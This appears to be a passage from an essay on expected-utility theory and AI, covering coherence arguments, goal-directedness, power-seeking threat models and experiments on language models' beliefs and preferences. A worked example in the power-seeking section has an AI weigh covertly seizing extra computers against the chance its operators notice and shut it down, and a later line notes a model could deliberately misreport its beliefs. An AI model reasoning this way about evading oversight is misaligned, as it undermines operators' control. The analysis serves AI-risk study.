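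Limiting outcomes to snapshots may still not exclude much behaviour. The traveller who returns to San Francisco is older, has new memories and may be sunburnt, so the final state is never exactly the same as the first. We can find an inconsistency only by ignoring details that people consider unimportant, and the theorems don't specify which details those are. Ngo would rather drop formal consistency and ask whether an agent is goal-directed, while acknowledging that this is a matter of judgement. According to a later note, Ngo no longer trusts the essay's exact definitions but still accepts its main point.

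The claim that an agent can be represented as an expected-utility maximiser can rule out some behaviour, but only after we have chosen a list of outcomes. That choice is an assumption about the agent, and it could be wrong.

### Pressure on agents that already have goals

Grace objects that finding a utility function to fit an agent's behaviour doesn't show that the agent is consistent. For example, two couples might be sitting in parked cars, one happy to stay there and the other arguing about whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. Both cars are stationary, but the second couple will probably settle the argument and drive off.

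Grace's other example is a software assistant that buys you a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. You now pay $6 a week instead of $5, but you can't attend the extra classes. Some utility function fits these choices, such as one that rewards agreeing to offers. But if the assistant actually wants you to have both a good membership and more money, it has a reason to change how it chooses.

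The developers of an inconsistent assistant would also have a reason to change it, and more consistent assistants might take its customers. Grace expects such pressures to make agents less wasteful without giving them completely different goals. An agent that values a red ball at anywhere between ten and fifteen blue ones is more likely to settle on twelve than to start wanting a particular sequence of twitches. An agent that stops undoing its own work will also usually look more goal-directed.

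This is a good reply to the claim that consistency has no effect on behaviour, but it doesn't establish how large the effect is. Grace points out that people still make Allais's choices after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution. According to AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), an agent will correct itself only if it can detect the inconsistency, stands to lose enough to make correcting it a priority, treats the loss as a reason to become consistent, and can change its preferences.

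In a comment on Grace's essay, Ngo objects that nobody has explained what an agent's internal preferences are. If we have to work them out from its behaviour, Shah's objection applies again. Ngo compares utility to the health points in a computer game, where a character dies when its points reach zero. We could prove theorems about health points, and a similar number might help doctors decide whom to treat first, but it would be little help in designing an artificial liver.

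We faced the same difficulty with beliefs when the engineer examined the internals of three programs that made identical choices. This could distinguish the programs, but the engineer still had to decide what would count as a belief. Grace's argument is most convincing when we can identify parts of a system that work against each other, as with the couple in the car.

### What would make the model informative

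Bales agrees with Shah that if we know only that an AI behaves as if it maximises expected utility, we can't rule out any behaviour. To make predictions, we also need to know something about its utilities and probabilities. If future systems descend from current ones, we might learn what goals to expect by studying current systems. Advanced AI might also tend to have fairly simple utility functions, perhaps because simple functions take less computation. For probabilities, Bales suggests arguing that the AI will be well calibrated and roughly follow the evidence.

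These additions make the model more useful, but they remove much of its original appeal, which was that it seemed to let us predict how AI would behave without knowing in detail how AI works. Once we know enough about a system's goals to apply the model, our predictions may depend mostly on that knowledge. Bales therefore recommends using expected utility alongside other models, including game theory and less formal accounts of goals.

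We can't discover an agent's goals just by watching it for long enough. Mindermann and Armstrong prove that an agent's policy doesn't determine both its goals and its method of planning, even if we observe the policy in many environments. For example, someone who loses every game of chess might be trying to win and playing badly, or trying to lose and playing well. Assuming that the agent maximises expected utility rules out bad planning, but we still have to separate its utilities from its probabilities.

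### The same goals and opposite choices

Suppose two AI systems control identical reservoirs, each above a town. A storm may come tonight, and each system has to decide whether to release water to make room for the rain. If it keeps the water and the storm comes, the town will flood. If it releases the water and the storm doesn't come, it will have wasted some of the town's supply. Both systems have the same utilities:

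| | Storm | No storm |
|---|---|---|
| Release the water | 80 | 60 |
| Keep the water | 0 | 100 |

They differ only in how likely they think a storm is.

| | Probability of a storm | Expected utility of releasing | Expected utility of keeping | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 × 80 + 0.9 × 60 = 62 | 0.9 × 100 = 90 | Keep |
| System 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 60 = 72 | 0.4 × 100 = 40 | Release |

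Both systems can satisfy every one of Savage's axioms, for the same reason that weather forecasters A and B could.

Releasing the water is the better choice whenever the probability of a storm is above 1/3. To predict what either system would do, someone who knew its utilities would still need to know which side of 1/3 its probability was on. The probability alone isn't enough either. If System 2 gave a flood a utility of 80 instead of 0, keeping the water would have an expected utility of 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 100 = 88, and System 2 would keep the water too.

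Savage's theorem derives the agent's probabilities and utilities from its complete ranking of acts. That ranking already includes whether the agent would rather keep the water or release it, so if we knew enough to derive the numbers, we would already know that preference and every other one we might want to predict.

The axioms are more useful when we know part of the ranking. Suppose we learn that System 2 will pay up to $60 for a bet that pays $100 if there is a storm. If it values money linearly, and equally in either kind of weather, its probability of a storm is 0.6. If we also know its utilities for the four results in the table, we can predict that it will release the water. The axioms let us predict a choice about water from a choice about money, but only with these extra assumptions about what the system values.

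### From representable to goal-directed

The axioms don't show that an intelligent system must care about anything, though people sometimes argue that an intelligent AI will satisfy them and must therefore have goals and seek power. In a reply to Grace, Shah explains that the criticism was meant for the step from intelligence to having goals. Shah accepts that consistency has further implications if we assume from the start that an AI cares about some fairly simple things.

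Grace and Shah largely agree once they separate two senses of having a goal. A system has goals weakly if it sometimes has some drive towards something, and strongly if it pursues its goals consistently and effectively. Pressure to be consistent might turn weak goals into strong ones, but there is no reason to think it would create goals in a system that had none.

We therefore need a premise about a representable agent's utility function to conclude that the agent is goal-directed. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* suggests that a system is goal-directed if the best way to predict it is to model it as an expected-utility maximiser. A chess program passes this test because it is easier to ask which move would help it win than to work through its code by hand. The twitching robot fails because a short program that repeatedly prints "twitch" would predict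 its behaviour as well as one that modelled the whole world and calculated the utility of each twitch.

Shah thinks this account of goal-directedness is reasonable but makes a poor argument that AI is dangerous. Many people's best available model of their laptop treats it as wanting something, and they have no reason to fear it. The account also offers another definition of "shortest program", which doesn't depend on who is making the prediction. On either definition, we have to know a good deal about a particular AI to tell whether it counts as goal-directed.

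### From goal-directed to power-seeking

An agent can pursue a goal without much use for power. An argument that it will seek power therefore needs a further premise, which Bales suggests is about the scope of the agent's goals. Suppose an AI gets one unit of utility for every game of chess it wins, at any time or place. More computers would let it play more games, and being switched off would stop it playing. An AI that only wants to win this afternoon's game has much less reason to acquire computers or avoid being switched off tomorrow.

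Narrow goals need not make an AI less useful. *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will…* argues that a programming system that cared only about the quality of its code could do human-level work just as well as one with broader goals. Developers may also prefer systems with limits on what they can do, because they don't want to lose their digital resources to a faulty one. The paper acknowledges that these considerations become weaker as AI approaches superintelligence.

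Even broad goals don't guarantee that an agent will seek power. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* follows J. Dmitri Gallow in separating the claim that power would help an agent achieve many possible goals from the claim that superintelligent agents will pursue it. Power can be useful to an agent but require too much sacrifice or risk to pursue.

For example, suppose an AI could take over some extra computers. This would be worth 20 units of utility to it if nobody noticed, but it would lose 80 if its operators noticed and shut it down. Where *p* is its probability that they will notice, the attempt is worth

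20 × (1 − *p*) − 80 × *p* = 20 − 100*p*

so the AI will try only if *p* is below 0.2. Two systems with the same broad goal could therefore behave in opposite ways, just as the reservoir systems did. To predict that a goal-directed AI will seek power, we need to assume that its goals are broad and that it expects some available way of gaining power to be worth the risk.

### From consistent to well informed

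An AI can satisfy every axiom of subjective expected utility theory and still have badly mistaken beliefs, such as continuing to expect rain throughout a dry season. Its consistency therefore doesn't guarantee that it will know which of its plans would work, though predictions about advanced AI often assume that it will. To conclude that an AI is well informed, we need a separate premise, such as that it has learned from relevant evidence or has performed well on tasks that depend on the beliefs in question.

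False beliefs can make an AI more dangerous. Suppose the AI that could take over extra computers thinks there is a 10% chance that its operators will notice, when the chance is really 50%. It expects to gain 20 − 10 = 10 units, so it tries, but on average it will lose 30. A better-informed AI with the same goals would leave the computers alone.

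## Tests of beliefs and choices in language models

Researchers have begun to test whether language models have the properties that the theorems assume. These models generate text in response to a prompt and underlie most current AI agents. An experimenter can ask the same model thousands of questions, each in a new conversation with no record of its earlier answers, so the model can't adjust its later answers to match them, as people may do when they remember what they said.

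These experiments can show whether a probability function fits a model's answers, and sometimes whether those probabilities are accurate. Whether the model has the beliefs that the function describes also depends on which view of belief is right. None of them tests what a model ought to believe.

### Do stated probabilities obey the laws of probability?

*Dutch Books for Language Models* tested 15 models on 100 cases, each about one company's shares on one day in late 2025. Each model received the last 60 daily returns and gave a probability that the next day's return would fall within a certain range. Four ranges combine into 14 events, and the experimenters asked about each event in a separate conversation.

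In one case, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a small fall, 0.3833 to a small rise, and 0.8167 to one or the other. The last figure should have been the sum of the first two, 0.7833. With a $1 bet on each event, a bookmaker could guarantee a profit of about 3.3 cents, or 1.1 cents per dollar staked.

This profit also measures how far the answers are from being coherent. If it is 1.1 cents per dollar, the model could make its answers coherent by changing each by at most 1.1 percentage points. This distance averaged 0.2 points for the most coherent model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, and about 20 points for the least coherent, Mistral Small 3.2.

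The models differed much less in accuracy. Their average Brier scores (one squared error per event) ranged from 0.197 to 0.216, while always answering 50% would score 0.25. The more coherent models tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. This doesn't show that coherence made them accurate, since better models may be better at both. Some of the models may also have seen the actual share prices in training, although GPT-OSS-120B came out too early for that.

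Incoherence depended heavily on how the experimenters asked the questions. When GPT-OSS-120B answered all 14 questions in one conversation, its incoherence almost disappeared. Irrelevant remarks in the prompt, such as a user's comment that their gut feeling was around 70%, could make its incoherence about ten times worse. Random variation wasn't the main cause of the incoherence, because 95% of the model's answers were identical in all five repetitions.

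*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found the same contrast. When asked in separate conversations, models often gave probabilities that didn't add up to 1, gave a claim a higher probability than something it implies, or changed their answer when the same event was described differently. Within a single conversation, the stronger models were mostly coherent. Models that answered without reasoning first were poor at updating on evidence, even in a simple task where Bayes' theorem gives an exact answer. According to *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025), earlier studies found that larger models break the laws of probability less often than smaller ones.

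These results are evidence about whether models can be represented as having coherent beliefs. No single probability function exactly fits all the answers a typical model gives in separate conversations, though one comes close for the best models. The Brier scores measure accuracy. Neither result shows that the numbers a model states are what it believes.

### Preferences over 500 outcomes

Representation theorems start from preferences instead of stated probabilities. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, described 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot, and asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer. A model could answer only "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers into a probability that the model would choose one outcome over the other.

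They then looked for utilities that would explain these probabilities. In their statistical model, the utility of each outcome varies randomly around an average μ with variance σ², so the probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

Φ[(μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If *x*'s average utility is higher by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84% of the time.

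The fit improved as models became larger and more capable. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a preference cycle, compared with the 25% expected if every choice were a coin toss. The more capable models also came closer to valuing a gamble at its expected utility, even when the prompt didn't give the chances. For instance, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election was roughly the average of the utilities of particular candidates winning, weighted by their chances, as in Jeffrey's averaging formula.

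The results are good evidence that utility functions approximately fit large models' answers, which bears on representability. But the design hides some of the violations that matter most for the theorems:

- A model with a preferential gap between two outcomes still has to answer "A" or "B". Mazeika and colleagues treat decisive answers as a sign of completeness, but a model might settle such cases by some fixed habit. A better test would be to improve one outcome slightly and see whether the choices change.
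- If a model always chooses whichever option comes first, combining the two orders makes it look indifferent. This hides the kind of inconsistency that Ramsey described.
- The models only stated which outcomes they preferred. When they answered open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, even the largest chose the option with the highest fitted utility only a little over 60% of the time.

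Mazeika and colleagues could also predict a model's utilities from its internal activity with a simple linear formula. In larger models, this worked almost as well as fitting utilities to the answers directly. This is some evidence that the models have these preferences in the realist's sense, but a realist would still want to know whether the models use this information when they choose.

### Do stated probabilities explain decisions?

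*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the probabilities a model states could be the beliefs behind its decisions. The experimenters used 200 patient descriptions from each of four medical settings: heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and colic in crying babies. They tested GPT-5 with minimal and with high reasoning effort, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout. For each case, a model gave a probability that the patient had the condition. In a separate conversation, it diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or declined to decide. The experimenters repeated this five times.

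#### Whether decisions contain extra information

If the stated probability is the model's real belief, it should reflect all the model's information about whether the patient is ill. Once we know that probability, we should learn nothing more about the patient's condition from the model's decision.

For example, suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% probability of heart disease. It diagnoses 40 of them with the disease, and 18 of those 40 (45%) have it, compared with 12 of the other 60 (20%). The stated probability is perfectly calibrated, because 30 of the 100 patients are ill. But the patients it diagnosed were ill more often than the others, so its decisions used information that the stated probability didn't reflect. Conversely, a model whose stated probabilities were all 20 points too high could pass the test.

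All 16 combinations of model and medical setting failed. To measure the size of the failures, Yamin and colleagues predicted each patient's condition from the stated probability alone, and then from both the probability and the decision. The table shows how much adding the decision reduced the squared error.

| Model | Heart disease | Colic | Fever | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 18% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
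| GPT-5, high reasoning | 10% | 7% | 2% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22% | −3% | 2% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15% | 11% | 5% | 30% |

A negative figure means that adding the decision made the predictions slightly worse. Yamin and colleagues describe the failures as small for the strongest models, which is fair for fever and diabetes but less so for heart disease.

#### Whether decisions follow the probabilities

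The other test is whether a model's choices shift in a consistent direction as its stated probability rises. With three possible decisions, we first need to know how much more valuable each one is when the patient is ill than when the patient is healthy. Suppose these differences are 0 for ruling the condition out, 0.5 for declining to decide and 1 for diagnosing it. If a model rules the condition out 80% of the time and declines 20% of the time at low stated probabilities, its average is 0.1. If it rules the condition out 20% of the time, declines 50% and diagnoses 30% at higher ones, its average rises to 0.55, so its choices move in the right direction.

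The experimenters divided the stated probabilities into five groups and, without assuming particular scores, searched for scores that would make the average rise from each group to the next. The choices clearly passed in nine of the 16 combinations, none of which involved diabetes. In another six, the results were compatible with choices that never moved in the wrong direction, but they didn't establish a steady rise. The remaining combination, Llama on fever, failed.

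#### Why the case description can't affect utility

Yamin and colleagues allow almost any utility function that depends only on the decision and on whether the patient is ill. If utility could also depend on the description of the case, a utility function like Shah's could explain any behaviour without any beliefs.

Under this restriction, a model can fail the first test because of its values, even if its stated probabilities are its real beliefs. Suppose a model thinks two patients are equally likely to be ill, but is more willing to diagnose the older one because it considers a missed illness more harmful at that age. If age also predicts illness in a way that the stated probabilities miss, the model's decisions will contain information about illness that those probabilities lack, and it will fail the test. Yamin and colleagues accept that values and unstated beliefs can explain the same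 behaviour, and choose to count anything that predicts illness as part of the model's beliefs. Savage makes a similar choice when he assumes that utility doesn't depend on the state.

With this restriction, a kind of representation theorem holds: a model's decisions pass both tests exactly when they could have come from an agent that believes the stated probabilities and approximately maximises expected utility. "Approximately" allows the agent to choose partly at random, as long as it is more likely to choose better options. Passing would therefore show only that the model can be represented as having the stated beliefs. A sufficiently sophisticated model could pass while deliberately misreporting its beliefs.

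#### Coherence is a separate matter

The same study checked whether the stated probabilities were consistent with each other. Suppose a language model gives a patient a 40% chance of an abnormal heart trace, and a 50% chance of heart disease if the trace is abnormal and 10% if it is normal. Its overall probability of heart disease should then be 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 10% = 26%. The language models' answers usually broke this rule by much more than those of a simple statistical model trained on the correct probabilities. Language models that did well on the decision tests didn't necessarily do well on this one.

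Another test resembles Savage's P4, which requires that an agent's beliefs not depend on the prize. When the prompt added that the experimenters would score answers by their squared error, GPT-5 with high reasoning typically changed its probabilities by 0.07, less than the 0.09 variation between its repeated answers to the original question. Llama's probabilities changed by 0.22, while its repeated answers varied by 0.10.

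### One hidden number for each case

The tests above treat a single stated number as the candidate for the model's belief. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, instead infer the belief from many answers. They assume that a model has one hidden degree of belief between 0 and 1 for each case, and that its answers reflect this number imperfectly. If so, an observer who infers the number from some answers should be able to predict the others.

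They tested nine models in three domains, with 500 cases in each:

- deciding whether to screen a patient for chronic kidney disease
- judging whether a player in the game Werewolf is secretly a werewolf
- predicting which of two conditions in a social science experiment will produce the higher average result

Each case had 16 prompts, of which three asked how likely the event was and 13 asked for a decision. In the statistical model, each decision must become more likely as a hidden number rises, so the model can't fit arbitrary behaviour.

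Smolin and Wilder used the three probability answers to predict the 13 decisions, and the decisions to predict the probability answers. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They also explained about 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. Scores were much lower for weaker models and broadly rose with general capability. Adding a second hidden number didn't noticeably improve the predictions.

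After fitting the statistical model to two domains, Smolin and Wilder could also predict the strongest models' decisions in the third with high accuracy. For these models, the single stated probability provided over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. It is therefore a good measure of whatever guides their decisions, though it is a much worse measure for weaker models.

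#### The same decision in different words

Some of the prompts described the same decision in three ways. For a patient who may have kidney disease, one version was to screen if the probability was at least 20%. Another stated that missing a case was four times as costly as an unnecessary screening. The third offered a bet that won 4 points if the patient had the disease and lost 1 point if not. If *p* is the probability of disease, the bet is worth taking when

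4*p* − (1 − *p*) ≥ 0

which is when *p* is at least 0.2. The costs give the same threshold, so an agent that maximises expected points or minimises expected costs should make the same choice each time.

Smolin and Wilder examined three models closely. The strongest, GPT-5.6 Terra, came closest to the instructed thresholds. The smaller Qwen3 32B and Gemma 3 4B were further off, and their thresholds changed with the wording. Models often required a higher probability to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision. This could be caution about risk, but it means that inferring a weaker model's probabilities from its bets would give different answers from inferring them from its other decisions.

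In 2025, Arka Pal and colleagues compared models' bets with their stated beliefs, and Smolin and Wilder cite them among those who argue that the two are inconsistent. The new results suggest that this inconsistency occurs mostly in weaker models. Even in those models, a single hidden number may influence all the answers without the model converting it consistently into probabilities and bets.

#### Which agent has the belief?

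A language model often writes out its reasoning before it answers, and the reasoning can differ each time. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 each generate five pieces of reasoning about each of 30 cases per domain, then asked the model for a probability five times after each piece. About half of the variation in a model's probabilities for the same case came from differences in the reasoning.

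Savage's theorem describes one agent with one ranking of acts. If each conversation can lead the same model to a different belief, it may be more accurate to treat each conversation as a separate agent. Incoherence between conversations would then be more like disagreement between agents than contradiction within one. Differences between conversations don't explain all of the incoherence, since GPT-OSS-120B gave nearly the same incoherent answers every time.

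Smolin and Wilder's results are the strongest evidence here that capable models can be represented as having beliefs. An interpretivist would also take such successful predictions of behaviour as evidence that the models do have beliefs, while a realist would want to find the probability inside the model. The results don't show that the beliefs are accurate, because a model could base all 16 answers on the same mistaken belief.

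### Inferring what a model values

If we accept a model's stated probabilities as its beliefs, we can use its decisions to work out its utilities. Suppose a model gives a patient a 30% chance of being ill and diagnoses the illness. If a missed illness has disutility *m* and a false alarm has disutility *f*, the expected disutility is 0.3 × *m* for ruling the illness out and 0.7 × *f* for diagnosing it. The diagnosis makes sense only if *m* is at least 7/3 times *f*. If the model's real probability was 50%, *m* need only be at least as large as *f*.

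*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to the same four models and medical settings. It estimated the penalties for false alarms, missed illnesses and declining to decide that best explained each model's decisions, and also asked the models to report the penalties they would use. The table shows how often a model's decision was the best one given its stated probability, first under the estimated penalties and then under the reported ones.

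| Model | Costs inferred from decisions | Costs the model reported | Inferred costs, with the model's own probability in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 82.2% | 24.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 74.6% | 58.0% | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.1% | 41.2% | 94.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61.3% | 54.8% | 85.0% |

The inferred costs explain most decisions, so the models can be roughly represented as expected-utility maximisers on these tasks. In some settings, however, a model nearly always declined to decide, which a very low cost of declining explains with little reference to the model's beliefs, so the scores there are easier to achieve than they look. The reported costs predict the models' decisions poorly.

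Reminding models of their own stated probabilities made their decisions much more consistent, but it also changed their inferred utilities. The models became more decisive, as if declining to decide now had a lower utility. The same happened when the prompt contained the correct probability. The experimenters had predicted how much the decisions would improve if only the models' beliefs changed. These predictions had a weak negative correlation (−0.26) with the actual improvements, but the correlation rose to 0.75 once the experimenters allowed for the change in utilities.

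This is a problem for anyone who wants to adjust a model's beliefs and values independently. Savage's theorem separates probabilities from utilities in a single fixed ranking, but it doesn't imply that new information will leave the utilities unchanged. Changing the values directly worked somewhat better. When a prompt specified the costs to use, the models' inferred costs usually moved in the right direction, but they often undershot or overshot the target and sometimes moved the wrong way.

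The estimates depend on the stated probabilities being close to the model's beliefs. Adding random errors to the probabilities hardly changed the inferred costs for the ordinary prompts. A systematic error could change them more, as the example of 30% and 50% shows. The earlier study also found that the stated probabilities leave out some of the information the models have.

### "Superficial beliefs"

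Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, studied whether models can identify the reasons for their choices. They tested four small models, each with and without extended reasoning. The models chose between two options, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes, and named the attribute that mattered most. In one version of the task, the options were drugs rated on efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. Other versions used public policies and software.

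One study fitted a weight for each attribute to a model's choices in 400 problems, then used the weights to predict its choices in 100 new ones. The predictions were right 80.4% of the time. The attribute the model named as most important matched the most important one according to the weights only 61.0% of the time. The two disagreed much less often when one attribute clearly outweighed the rest, so some of the mismatches were cases where the top attributes had similar weights.

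To test whether the weights or the model's own explanation was the better guide to its choices, the experimenters removed information about one attribute and asked again. In 314 cases where the weights and the explanation identified different attributes, removing the one identified by the weights changed the choice 59.2% of the time, compared with 36.0% for the one the model had named. The weights were therefore more closely related to the causes of the choices than the explanation was.

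Freedman and Toni call this pattern a "superficial belief", borrowing the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's view that believing something depends on stable patterns of behaviour, not on internal workings. The weights are closer to utilities than to credences, because the prompt states every attribute and the models don't have to judge how likely anything is. The experiment supports the claim that small models can be represented as having stable priorities, but it gives no evidence about whether they have accurate beliefs about drugs.
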